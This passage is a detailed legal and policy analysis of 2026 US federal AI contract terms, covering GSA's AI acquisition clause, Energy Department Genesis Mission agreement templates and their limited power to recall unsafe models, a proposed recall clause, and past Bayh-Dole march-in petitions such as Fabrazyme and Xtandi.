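If the fault lies in the base model, which the government's rights do not cover, the agency can stop using its own version while the vendor goes on selling the base model to everyone else. Dividing the property can also be awkward. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base weights alone and store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The government can own the adapter, but it does nothing without the vendor's model. Other methods adjust all the weights and produce a single file in which nobody can separate the government's part from the vendor's.

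A revised draft in June made this harder by stating that contractors need not disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency could own a fine-tune but have no clear right to inspect it or take it to another supplier.

Software companies, by contrast, objected that the ownership terms were too broad. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), from a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that the definition could capture fine-tuning that improves a company's general product. A vendor might improve fraud detection for all its customers, adapt it slightly for one agency and then find that it could not use the improvement elsewhere. BSA wanted the government to own only work done exclusively for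 it and at its expense. The complaint about incentives is reasonable, and the narrower definition would still cover a bespoke model.

BSA also argued that nobody can feasibly isolate or remove data once a model has been trained on it. If so, a vendor that had trained on government data could comply with a demand to remove it only by deleting the model or retraining it without that data. A deletion clause would therefore give an agency seeking a recall more power than its wording suggests.

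### From draft to policy

GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register to collect comments before it chose between a quick policy change and formal rulemaking (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It made the policy change first, with rulemaking to follow. The agency received more than 75 comments and issued the final clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its own purchasing regulation (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking, which had no dates as of October. GSA planned to include the clause in November in its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of government-wide contracts (Wiley, *GSA Releases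 Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

The terms moved a long way between March and October:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contract is for AI capabilities | A large language model processes government data | The government is buying a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, that handles government data |
| Who else must comply | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Companies in four defined roles, including the model's developer | Subcontractors that handle government data |
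| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) found that the June draft still required contractors to assign ownership of custom developments to the government as soon as they created them. Will's account of the final changes mentions no change to this term, so it is probably still in the clause. The final clause includes the duty to report weakened guardrails within seven days and the government's right to run its own safety tests.

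The power to suspend use "at any time" is the closest the clause comes to an emergency stop. The agency no longer needs to identify a performance problem first, but the power covers only the government's own use.

GSA had more trouble with the flow-down terms. The company that sells AI to an agency often did not build the model, and BSA pointed out that the seller would then have to make its supplier accept the government's conditions. Large developers have little reason to agree, and the publisher of an open-weight model may have no contract with the seller. BSA also said that 10 U.S.C. 3459 will bar the Pentagon from forcing contract clauses on commercial subcontractors unless the clauses are on a list the Pentagon has yet to publish.

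The final clause largely drops the attempt to bind developers who never handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this, and its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This approach is sensible for protecting government records, the clause's main purpose, but much less helpful for a recall, because the developer of a faulty base model may be the only party able to repair it and may owe the government nothing. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors were relieved by the changes but still worried about applying them.

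### Rights that can weaken safeguards

The government can also use its contractual rights to remove safety measures. The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, so the ban on refusals would mainly have affected filters and usage rules outside the model.

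The draft followed a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Anthropic would not loosen safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump barred federal agencies from using its tools. An agency might reasonably say that a supplier should not decide which lawful work the government can do. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the terms would make AI tools less safe by requiring them to respond regardless of the risks.

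GSA removed both provisions in June. Jenner & Block report that the revised licence covered only the purposes and work defined in the contract. But the June draft also tightened a duty to follow "unbiased AI principles", which required truthful and ideologically neutral answers. Vendors now had to ensure compliance, rather than make commercial efforts to comply as in March. Jenner & Block advised contractors to check whether their suppliers' content moderation and safety guardrails would meet this duty. BSA thought the draft contradicted itself by requiring vendors to detect and reduce bias while apparently forbidding them to filter outputs. The final clause drops most of this language and requires reasonable efforts to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty.

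The drafts could also have hindered a vendor that wanted to recall its own model. The licence was still irrevocable in June, and BSA warned that this might prevent a contractor from suspending access after misuse. A developer that switched off a model for all its customers after discovering a dangerous fault could have breached its federal contracts. The March draft also would have required vendors to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version before retiring the old one, with no exception for an old version that had become unsafe.

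## What the Energy Department's 2026 AI agreements provide

While GSA was writing terms for AI that agencies buy, the Department of Energy needed terms for models it helps outsiders build, often from its own scientific data. Congress called for such models in section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the 2025 budget law. The department's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) explains how it planned to carry this out. A consortium of public and private partners would prepare data from the national laboratories and use it to develop "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The partners must then provide the models to scientists through government, academic and private systems, including cloud services.

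The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is a set of contract templates posted on 2 July 2026. Teams negotiate the details, so a signed award may differ. An award winner signs a main agreement with the department, with one appendix on patents and another on data. Team members also sign agreements with each other. If a national laboratory takes part, the templates include a short "bridge agreement" between the laboratory and the company, and a longer accompanying data use agreement. Private contractors run most of the national laboratories, so "the laboratory" in these documents usually means a contractor.

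The main agreement is an "other transaction", which the department distinguishes from a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The Bayh-Dole Act covers only those three, so it probably doesn't apply to these awards automatically. The department instead wrote the government-use licence, march-in rights and title reversion into the patent appendix, and it could have added a safety recall the same way.

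### Who owns the weights

Federal grant rules leave it unclear whether weights count as data. These agreements resolve this by defining an "AI Artifact" to cover datasets, code, prompts, outputs and models, "including architectures, parameters, and weights", that a team creates, uses or improves under its project agreement. Because the definition covers what the team uses, it includes a base model the company brings to the project. The data use agreement calls this a "background" artifact to distinguish it from what the project develops.

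Each party owns what it develops alone, and the parties share what they develop together. For fine-tunes, the data use agreement offers three alternatives:

- The party that does the fine-tuning owns the weights, subject to the licence terms of the base model.
- The parties own the weights jointly, again subject to any licences needed for the base model.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the task-specific weights. Each licenses its part to the other for government purposes and for the project.

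The choice affects who could stop distribution. A laboratory that owns the weights outright can decline to release them. Under joint ownership, it probably couldn't stop its partner from releasing them, because US patent and copyright law normally lets each co-owner use the property and license it nonexclusively without the other's consent. Under the split arrangement, the company holds the weights, and the laboratory would have to argue that nobody may run them without its architecture and code.

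The government keeps an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to copy, adapt and distribute the project's copyrightable works, whoever owns the model. The data appendices add a similar licence for all data delivered to the department. These licences are more useful for repairs than a patent licence. The project's milestones include delivering a working model, so the department should have the weights as well as permission to change them. It could correct a fault and offer scientists the new version. In a proprietary project, though, it must normally keep protected model data within the government and its contractors, typically for up to five years.

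Under one deployment option in the data use agreement, the company also receives an irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and distribute everything the project produced in order to deploy the models in the United States. Under the other option, the department and the laboratory receive that licence, and the company may share the project's artifacts only with its own support contractors, who must sign nondisclosure agreements. The second option would make a recall much easier because few people would have copies.

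If the company holds the irrevocable licence, the laboratory cannot cancel it even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The laboratory could argue that the licence was always subject to the agreement's safety terms, because another clause requires any external distribution to comply with them. But those terms mostly cover what the parties do before release.

The data use agreement contains one revocable licence, under which each party may withdraw permission to use its background artifacts. Nobody may keep using those artifacts after the project without a new licence. A company whose base model was fine-tuned may therefore have more power than the department to stop the use of the fine-tuned model.

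### Safety terms in the data use agreement

The Department of Energy's data use agreement requires a plan for managing risk, based on NIST's voluntary AI risk framework. It also has several more specific terms:

- Before releasing a model that could enable harms such as pathogen design, chemical weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, the parties must conduct a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
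- The parties may restrict access to high-risk models or keep them private. If they release one, they must attach usage restrictions and technical safeguards that suit the risk.
- Every released model must come with a document listing its limitations, known risks and recommended safeguards.
- Each party must promptly report security incidents affecting AI artifacts to the other, and they must coordinate their response.
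- The parties must record the source, history and licence terms of their training data. They must also keep training logs and version records good enough to reproduce results and support safety audits.
- Safety and misuse restrictions survive termination "as applicable by law and funding agreements".

The records would help an investigator find out which version had a fault and what data went into it. They would not show where copies had gone, because the agreement doesn't require a list of recipients.

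The testing requirement has a larger gap, because the parties must test a hazardous model but the agreement doesn't specify any result that would block its release. Restricted access is also optional. A laboratory and a company could therefore find a serious problem, describe it accurately in the accompanying document, add some safeguards and publish the model.

The incident term covers security incidents, such as a theft of model weights, but probably not a model that gives dangerous answers. The main agreement partly makes up for this by requiring an awardee to tell the department as soon as possible about deaths, injuries that require hospital treatment, failures of hazard controls and anything likely to attract wide media attention. These reports are part of project management, however, so the duty probably ends with the project, even though a model could cause its first serious accident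 years later.

The survival term is also weaker than it looks, because its qualification suggests that safety restrictions continue only where a law or funding agreement keeps them in force. The data-rights appendices survive without qualification.

### What happens after a breach

If an awardee breaks the main agreement, the department must send written notice of the breach, the correction it wants and a deadline at least 30 days away. For a material breach, the awardee has ten days to answer with a plan to cure it. If the awardee doesn't comply, the department can terminate the agreement and keep any money it has not yet paid. The awardee may appeal to the department's senior procurement executive, who makes the department's final decision. Either side can also end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice.

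Termination stops the project but does not withdraw the model. The department has probably finished paying for a model by the time thousands of people use it. The agreement lets the department take back payments over research-security risks, such as foreign influence, but has no similar provision for unsafe models.

It is also unclear whether skipping a red-team test would breach the main agreement. The testing duty is in the data use agreement, which the laboratory and the company sign and which the main agreement doesn't list among its parts. The laboratory could complain, seek mediation or end the collaboration. The department could terminate without cause even if the missed test isn't a breach.

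An indemnity may put more pressure on a company than any of this. The awardee must cover the government's liability from lawsuits that result from the project, except where the government was at fault. A company that expects injured users to sue therefore has a financial reason to withdraw a faulty model. But the company still makes the decision, and a small startup may have too little money for the threat of liability to matter.

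No clause in the templates lets the department or a laboratory order a released model withdrawn because it is unsafe. A few provisions come close:

- A laboratory can stop a company's work on its premises if the company breaks safety or security rules. This doesn't extend to models the company has already released.
- An awardee that thinks its results should be classified must restrict access while the department decides, for up to 30 days, or 90 days for certain nuclear information. It must then hand over whatever the department classifies. This could apply to a model that revealed weapons secrets, but a model can be dangerous without containing any.
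- Under the proprietary data appendix, all rights end at once if a rights holder's financial distress creates an unmanageable risk that data will pass to a "foreign country of concern". The department decides this in its "sole judgment", and the awardee must prevent further dissemination.

The last of these is almost a recall order. It ends rights immediately, requires the awardee to act and lets the department decide, but it is unrelated to how the model behaves.

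The parties can agree to more than the templates require. The data use agreement suggests an optional safety attachment covering red-team plans and release conditions, and the parties could add a withdrawal procedure to it.

### Two terms that apply after release

The Department of Energy's templates contain much stronger remedies for manufacturing abroad and for transfers to foreigners.

| | US manufacturing | Foreign transfers |
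|---|---|---|
| What the term covers | Inventions made under the award | Non-public data, which can include weights, and rights in inventions and copyrights |
| What breaks it | Making products abroad without approval | Giving access or rights to certain foreign-controlled entities without approval |
| What can follow | The government takes title to all inventions made under the award, and a licensee in breach loses its licence | The transfer is void at once |
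| Who must pass the term on | Anyone who licenses or transfers an invention | Anyone whose subcontract may involve non-public data |
| Main exception | The department agrees that US manufacture is not commercially feasible | A free licence to the general public |

The manufacturing term requires companies to make products based on a subject invention substantially in the United States. If the department finds a breach, it gives the awardee a chance to comment and then issues a written decision. If the department demands title in that decision, the awardee loses title to every subject invention under the agreement, without compensation. It also loses the free licence that awardees usually keep when title reverts.

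This term comes from a determination that the department signed on 7 June 2021 to promote domestic manufacture of its science and energy technologies. The department relied on the Bayh-Dole Act's "exceptional circumstances" provision, so it had to tie the restriction to the Act's purposes. One of those purposes is to promote inventions made by American industry and labour. Another is to protect the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions", which could be the basis for a determination about dangerous models.

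The remedy would still have limited effect on a model, because it transfers inventions, and weights are probably not patentable. The term also doesn't define manufacturing a model in the United States, so a company might dispute whether training on servers abroad was a breach.

The rule on foreign transfers directly covers nonpublic model weights. An awardee needs approval to give them to an entity controlled by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus or another listed country. For two years after the award ends, a similar ban covers entities under any other foreign control. A forbidden transfer gives the recipient no legal rights, but the recipient still has the files.

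Both bans exempt free licences to the general public, such as open-source licences. A company may therefore be allowed to post its weights where any Chinese laboratory can download them, even though sending them privately to one such laboratory would break the agreement. The exemption makes sense if the bans are meant to keep American companies from selling publicly funded technology to foreign rivals. It would defeat a safety clause, because openly released copies are the hardest to recall.

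### Open projects

The safety terms apply only if the parties sign the data use agreement, and open projects can skip it. The July templates include a version of the bridge agreement for open projects, in which the parties claim copyright in everything they produce, including weights, and publish it under an open-source licence when finished. Each party has 30 days to object to a publication, but the publishing party only has to consider the objections. The bridge agreement does not require red-teaming and has no provision for restricting access.

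This version seems to be a late addition, since an earlier set that the Department of Energy posted on 31 March 2026 listed only one bridge agreement. By July, the open version also appeared in the department's laboratory contracts. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), part of the contract for running a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, requires the open bridge agreement for projects that include open research. Other projects must use the standard bridge agreement and a data use agreement.

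The safety terms therefore depend on whether a project is proprietary, though they should depend on whether the model is dangerous. A proprietary model for sorting telescope images would need a plan for managing AI risk, while an open model for designing proteins might need no red-team test unless the team negotiated one. The main agreement offers optional wording that would require a model to resist attacks and misuse.

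The templates also favour openness by requiring each awardee to submit a plan for sharing its data and models before signing. An awardee that expects to depart from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source must give a specific justification. That definition doesn't allow a licence to prohibit particular uses, so a team that wanted to forbid weapons work would have to justify the restriction, even though the data use agreement requires restrictions of this kind for high-risk models.

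The department has since committed to open weights on a larger scale. In May, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, which specialises in open-weight models, would provide models to the national laboratories. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) announced a programme of open-weight models for science, beginning with Genesis-Science-1. The laboratories supply materials and research tasks and check the results, while Arcee AI (2026), the department's partner, finds the computing power, trains the model and releases it. If Arcee pays for the training itself, the government may have no Bayh-Dole rights in the result.

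According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the model will run approved tools in isolated environments, and people will approve decisions that involve safety, security or publication. These safeguards are part of the system around the model, and each institution that uses the weights has to set up its own. The page does not specify a licence or describe a way to withdraw a version.

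It does give the ability to "preserve a specific version for years" as a reason for open weights. Scientists need old versions to reproduce their results, but those versions retain their faults. A recall would have to let laboratories keep a faulty model to reproduce earlier results while stopping them from using it for new work.

### One model, three holders

To see how far the agreements reach, suppose a laboratory and a company use a Genesis award to build a model that designs industrial catalysts. They sign the data use agreement, and the company receives the irrevocable deployment licence. Red-team testing finds nothing serious. The company then licenses the weights to a startup, which fine-tunes them to design pesticides. Someone copies the startup's files and posts them online under a new name. A year later, a chemist discovers that every version will give workable instructions for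 making a nerve agent.

The company has obligations to both the department and the laboratory, but it ran the required tests, so it may not have breached any of them. The department can end the award if it is still running and withhold any unpaid funds. It can stop offering the model through its own systems and use its licence to prepare a corrected version. It can also ask the company to withdraw the original, but the company can refuse. The laboratory is in much the same position, although it can also stop any related work on its own site.

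The startup's obligations depend on how it got the model. If it was a subcontractor on the project, the company had to pass on the patent terms and, if non-public data might change hands, the ban on foreign transfers. The main agreement's list of terms to pass down includes security, confidentiality and data rights, but not safety. If the startup was just a customer, it owes its duties mainly to the company. The company had to impose usage restrictions if the model counted as high-risk, but nothing required it to reserve a right to recall the weights. If it did reserve that right, the company could order the startup to stop using the model, but the department couldn't make the company give that order.

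The person who reposted the weights has not agreed to any terms. The company could ask the hosting site to remove them and might sue for misuse of trade secrets or patent infringement, but it may have no copyright in the weights. The department can bring any of these claims only if it holds the relevant right.

If the project had been open, the startup would have been almost as free as the stranger. The data use agreement gives Apache 2.0 as an example of a suitable open-source licence, and parties to an open project could choose it too. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for users who follow its terms, which mostly concern notices and patents. The company could publish a warning and a better model, but it could not make those users switch.

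### A safety clause on the same pattern

The department could fill part of this gap with terms it already uses. A clause might read:

> If the Department finds in writing that a released version of a Project Model materially helps in making a biological or chemical weapon, or has a fault likely to cause death, serious injury or the failure of critical infrastructure, the Awardee will stop distributing and operating that version within 48 hours. The Awardee will notify everyone it supplied with the version, and will repair, replace or delete it as the Department directs. No licence permits use of that version, other than for safety research or secure archiving, until the Department accepts the repair. The Awardee will keep a list of recipients and include this clause in every subaward, licence and transfer, at any tier. Each recipient agrees that the Department may enforce the clause directly.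 This clause survives the Agreement.

Most of this has a precedent in the Department of Energy's templates. The foreign-transfer rule covers model weights and remains in force after the agreement ends, and the manufacturing rule binds every licensee of an invention. The simplified patent appendix provides a precedent for direct enforcement because it makes the patent terms a contract between the department and each subcontractor. The department could also copy the manufacturing rule's penalty and take title to the inventions of an awardee that ignored an order.

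The clause would also have to override the irrevocable deployment licence. The easiest way is to make that licence subject to the safety clause from the start. The company would keep its permanent right to deploy the model, except for any version the department had found dangerous.

In the catalyst example, the department could then order both the company and the startup to stop. The company would have to tell its customers and work on a repair, even though it had done all the required testing. The main argument for the clause is that it puts the duty on the organisation best able to fix the model, regardless of whether weights can be patented or copyrighted. It would also cost little when nothing went wrong, since the parties already keep most of the necessary records and would only have to add a list of recipients.

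Companies might stay away because a business that builds a product on a Genesis model would not want an official to be able to switch it off, and investors might feel the same. So far, strict terms don't seem to drive everyone away. The department selected nearly 300 projects less than three weeks after posting the July templates, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

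That evidence is only moderately reassuring. Many of the applicants were probably universities and laboratories that depend on federal money, and their selection doesn't show which terms they finally signed. A rule about factories may also barely affect a software company, while a recall could take away its main product. The department could reduce the burden on companies by limiting orders to the faulty version and paying for part of the repair when the company had followed the testing rules, though some companies would probably still decline.

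Lawyers would object that words like "material help" and "likely" are too vague, since a model that explains basic chemistry gives a weapons maker some help, just as a textbook does. The department could address this by publishing a list of dangerous capabilities, with a test for each. Its list of foreign countries of concern, which it can change without the awardee's consent, is a precedent. For faults outside the list of capabilities, the clause could require an actual incident or a failure that other experts can reproduce. Narrow triggers would miss some new dangers, but a company could know in advance what it was agreeing to.

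A more serious worry is that officials would use the clause to punish a company or university they disliked, or to suppress research with unwelcome results. The Trump administration threatened in 2025 to take over Harvard's patents, and it banned Anthropic's tools after the two clashed over safeguards, which gives this worry some basis. The existing templates offer little protection because the department handles appeals internally and awardees cannot appeal its research-security reviews.

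A safety clause would need stronger limits, because without them it could easily do more harm than good. The department should have to publish its evidence, except for details that would help an attacker, and an emergency order should expire after 30 days unless outside experts confirm the fault. The company should also have a quick appeal to someone independent of the department. The company would have to keep the model offline during the appeal, so a wrong order could still do damage, but only for a few weeks.

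No wording of the clause could bind someone who never accepted the terms. The clause would help indirectly by limiting the number of copies and giving the department a list of people to contact if one leaked. If investigators could trace a reposted model to its source, they might also learn who broke the agreement.

The clause would be most useful if the department also changed its open bridge agreement. The department could require red-team testing for every hazardous model and a trial period in which only approved users have the weights. If testers found a serious fault during the trial, the department could still recall every authorised copy. It could no longer do this after an open release, so it should set the test results a model must achieve before the parties publish it.

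## The record of march-in petitions and threats

Until the Department of Energy adds a safety clause to its agreements, an agency that wanted a dangerous model it had funded to be fixed would probably consider march-in first. As far as public records show, no agency has completed a march-in. Companies, patients and campaigners have asked for one at least nine times since 1980, and officials have raised the possibility themselves at least three times. Some patent owners made concessions even though no agency ordered them to license anything.

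### Nine petitions

Published counts of the petitions differ. The Congressional Research Service counted six in 2016, all to NIH, and believed that no other agency had received one. That total omits two petitions to the Department of Energy listed in Knowledge Ecology International's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*. The group campaigns for cheaper medicines and filed some of the petitions itself, so its judgments call for some caution, but its list gives names and dates for cases that few others describe.

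NIH's *Policies & Reports*, a web page of official documents, lists answers to seven petitions and one appeal. NIH refused the seventh petition, the second about the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, in 2023. The two Energy Department cases bring the total to nine, or ten if one counts the separate petition to the Army that began the second Xtandi effort.

| Petition | Agency | What the petitioners wanted | Time to an answer | Result |
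|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellPro, 1997 | NIH | To keep selling a medical device | 5 months | Refused |
| Ventana, 1999 | Energy | A licence for genetic tests | About 30 months | Settled, with a licence |
| Berkeley HeartLab, 2002 | Energy | A licence for a blood test | Unknown | Unknown |
| Norvir, 2004 | NIH | A cheaper HIV drug | About 6 months | Refused |
| Xalatan, 2004 | NIH | A cheaper glaucoma drug | Almost 8 months | Refused |
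| Fabrazyme, 2010 | NIH | More of a scarce drug | 4 months | Refused |
| Norvir, 2012 | NIH | A cheaper HIV drug | About a year | Refused |
| Xtandi, 2016 | NIH and Defense | A cheaper cancer drug | 5 months | Refused |
| Xtandi, 2019 | Army, later NIH | A cheaper cancer drug | About 4 years | Refused |

NIH refused all seven march-in petitions it received, and it never opened a formal proceeding on any of them. It therefore answered most of them within a year, although the full procedure could take much longer.

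### Companies that wanted a competitor's patent

In March 1997, CellPro's lawyers asked NIH to march in to stop a court from taking the company's Ceprate, a device for processing bone marrow, off the market. A court had found that CellPro infringed patents that Johns Hopkins University held on NIH-funded work. The lawyers included Birch Bayh, the former senator who had co-sponsored the Act. They argued that Hopkins and its licensees had neither brought a product to patients nor met their health needs. CellPro's second argument was strong because FDA, the federal drug and device regulator, had approved no other device of this kind.

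Harold Varmus, NIH's director, refused the petition in August. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH thought that Hopkins and its licensees were making reasonable efforts to bring their own device to market, and noted that they had not tried to shut CellPro down immediately. NIH was also wary of "forced attempts to influence the marketplace for the benefit of a single ...", which might discourage investors from backing federally funded technology.

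NIH still gave patients some protection. Knowledge Ecology International reports that NIH did not let Hopkins enforce an injunction against the Ceprate until FDA had approved the competing device. CellPro later went bankrupt and the Ceprate disappeared, although some cancer doctors preferred it. Knowledge Ecology International blames the bankruptcy on NIH's refusal to march in. The infringement ruling probably contributed too, since a march-in licence would not have cancelled what CellPro owed for past infringement.

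The Ceprate is the only product in the nine cases that a patent from federally funded research helped drive off the market. Hopkins used a patent owner's ordinary right to exclude others. The government had no such right, and used its influence to keep the device in hospitals longer.

The two Energy Department cases involved inventions from contractor-run national laboratories, and many Genesis Mission models will be built or tested under the same arrangement. In June 1999 Ventana Medical Systems petitioned the Energy Secretary over a method for staining particular chromosomes. Two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had invented it, the University of California owned the patent, and the company Vysis had the exclusive licence. The department spent about 30 months on fact-finding before the parties settled and Ventana got a licence.

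Ventana is the only one of the nine petitioners known to have obtained the licence it wanted. The risk of an unfavourable decision may have pushed Vysis and the university to settle, but companies in long disputes often settle anyway. The 30-month delay would be a serious problem with an AI model, because a developer might replace the model several times in that period while other people kept copying the faulty version.

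Berkeley HeartLab's petition of November 2002 was mainly a complaint about favouritism. Former employees of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had obtained a licence to a method of analysing lipoproteins, the particles that carry fat in the blood, and were selling it through a new company. Berkeley HeartLab alleged a conflict of interest, which is not one of the four grounds for march-in, and asked for its own licence on commercial terms. Knowledge Ecology International does not report the outcome.

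### Petitions about price

In December 2003, Abbott Laboratories raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug, by 400%. The nonprofit Essential Inventions petitioned NIH the following month, arguing that Abbott was not offering the drug on reasonable terms. The nonprofit proposed that generic manufacturers pay Abbott a 5% royalty and contribute to a fund for new research.

NIH held a public hearing in May 2004, the only one in any march-in case. Bayh, who had asked for march-in on CellPro's behalf seven years earlier, testified in support of Abbott, which his law firm now represented. Abbott responded to the petition by offering to reverse the price rise for federal programmes. According to Knowledge Ecology International, these programmes covered roughly 70% of patients receiving HIV drugs, and the offer clearly influenced NIH. In July NIH refused to march in, finding that Abbott had made the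 drug sufficiently available. It left drug pricing to Congress and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was the right body to examine whether the price rise was anticompetitive.

Essential Inventions had filed a second petition on the same day, over the glaucoma drug Xalatan. Pfizer was charging Americans two to five times as much as patients in other rich countries. NIH refused the petition in September 2004, holding that Pfizer had achieved practical application by making the drug and selling it to the public, and that reasonable terms did not require the same price as abroad. Petitioners filed again over Norvir in 2012, asking NIH to march in whenever a drug cost more in the United States than in comparable countries. NIH replied in November 2013 that a price gap met none of the four grounds.

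The Xtandi petitioners tried to remove one practical obstacle by finding a manufacturer. In January 2016 Knowledge Ecology International and the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment petitioned NIH and the Defense Department over the drug, which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had developed with Army and NIH grants. Its average wholesale price was $129,269 a year. In April Biolyse Pharma offered to supply federal programmes for $3 a pill, about 95% less than Medicare was paying. NIH refused the petition in June because sales were rising and it saw no evidence of a shortage. The petitioners appealed to the Secretary of Health and Human Services in 2017, but Francis Collins, the NIH director whose decision they were appealing, sent the reply.

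Clare Love and David Reed petitioned the Army about the same drug in February 2019. They relied on a Senate committee's criteria for when the price of a drug funded by the Defense Department was unreasonable. The campaign later reached NIH, which on 21 March 2023 declined to march in (AAMC, *NIH Declines to ‘March-In’ on Cancer Drug, NIST Releases New Bayh-Dole Regulations*). According to the law firm Goodwin's analysis, *NIH Again Refuses to Exercise March-In Rights to Control Drug Price* (2023), NIH again treated the drug's wide availability as evidence of practical application.

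The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, rejected an appeal in February 2024, five years after the petition to the Army. Goodwin's *Would Exercising March-In Rights Lower Biologic Prices* (2025) quotes the department's reasons, which included the patent's remaining life and the "lengthy administrative process" that march-in would involve.

In the price cases, then, NIH read practical application in the way that would let a popular but unsafe model pass.

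Campaigners have also asked for the government-use licence. In 1999 Ralph Nader and two colleagues asked NIH to let the World Health Organization use medical inventions that the government had funded. Varmus refused to make a general arrangement. He wrote in his reply, which Knowledge Ecology International quotes, that the licence "does not provide rights or access to a licensee's final product". With AI, the final product would be the trained model, so Varmus's reading supports the view that an agency cannot use this licence to demand a model's weights.

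### The Fabrazyme shortage

Of these cases, the Fabrazyme petition came closest to a safety emergency. Fabry disease is an inherited disorder in which fatty substances build up in cells, damaging the kidneys and heart and raising the risk of stroke. Robert Desnick and colleagues at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine used an NIH grant to develop a replacement for the enzyme that patients lack. Mount Sinai patented the invention and licensed it exclusively to Genzyme, which sold the enzyme as Fabrazyme, the only US-approved treatment for the disease.

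In June 2009 Genzyme found a virus in its Massachusetts plant and stopped production to clean it. *Timeline for Fabrazyme, Replagal* (Cassedy and Love, 2014) records that a working group of company and patient representatives advised doctors to cut Fabrazyme use to about 80% of normal, and then to 30% in September. That autumn FDA inspectors found serious quality failures at the plant, and metal, fibre, rubber and glass in some of the company's drugs. In May 2010 Genzyme signed a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) that included a $175 million payment.

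Three patients petitioned HHS that August on the health-or-safety ground. In *Petition to Use Authority Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, Carik, Hochendoner and Bova (2010) asked for an open licence that would let any qualified company make the drug for a 5% royalty. Their doses had fallen by 70% and their symptoms had returned, while newly diagnosed patients could not start treatment. The petitioners also cited reports that one patient might have died because of a reduced dose, but Genzyme disputed this.

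Better evidence of harm came in October, when the European Medicines Agency found that reports of adverse events had risen in step with the number of patients on low doses. Most of the early reports concerned pain, and later ones involved the heart, the nervous system and the kidneys. Reports then fell as patients returned to full doses or switched to Replagal, a similar drug that Shire sold in Europe. Such reports can't prove what caused each injury, but the rise and fall is what one would expect if low doses were letting the disease progress.

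Collins refused the petition on 1 December 2010. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Statements by KEI and others on NIH rejection of Fabrazyme March-In Request*, NIH had not given the patients a hearing.

### Why the Fabrazyme petition failed

NIH accepted that Genzyme could not meet patients' needs. It refused to march in because it did not think a licence would help. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Carik v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, a ruling in a later suit by the patients, sets out NIH's reasons:

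- A new manufacturer would need years of clinical studies and regulatory approval before it could supply anyone.
- NIH had no information that any company expected approval of a competing version soon.
- The patent did not stop companies from running the necessary trials, because US law exempts such trials from infringement.
- Genzyme was working on the shortage in good faith and expected to restore full supply in the first half of 2011.

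The history of Replagal supports NIH on the main point. The dates that Cassedy and Love give show that the US patent did not keep Replagal from American patients. The Federal Circuit had held in 2003 that Replagal did not infringe the patent, so Shire did not need a march-in licence to it. Genzyme's separate period of exclusive sales under the law on drugs for rare diseases ended in April 2010, before the patients petitioned. Shire still needed FDA approval. In 2001, FDA had told Replagal's previous owner that the evidence of clinical benefit was insufficient. Shire withdrew its own final application in March 2012 because it expected FDA to require more trials.

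Shire gave free Replagal to about 140 American patients, roughly a fifth of those on treatment, through special access programmes. Those programmes therefore helped patients more during the shortage than a licence to Shire could have.

NIH was much less successful at predicting when the shortage would end. Genzyme announced another production failure in March 2011 and moved some of its stock from American to foreign patients, describing this as sharing the loss globally. The trade publication PharmaVoice reports that American patients received no doses for a period that August. Genzyme restored full supply in March 2012.

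When NIH refused the petition, it promised to reconsider if Genzyme fell behind its forecast or another manufacturer came forward. Genzyme fell behind, and NIH still did not march in. A licence would probably have helped no more in 2011 than in 2010, since any new manufacturer still needed approval. But the promise to reconsider was of little use to patients if missing the forecast could not change the result.

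NIH (2013) noted in its letter closing the case that no manufacturer had ever asked for a licence. NIH could reasonably see this as confirmation that the patent was not the obstacle. The patients wanted the licence first, to give a company a reason to invest, while NIH wanted a company to come forward first. The patients had a point about the order, but the licence would have been a weak incentive because the patent had less than five years left. A company that began trials in 2010 might have finished them only shortly before it expired.

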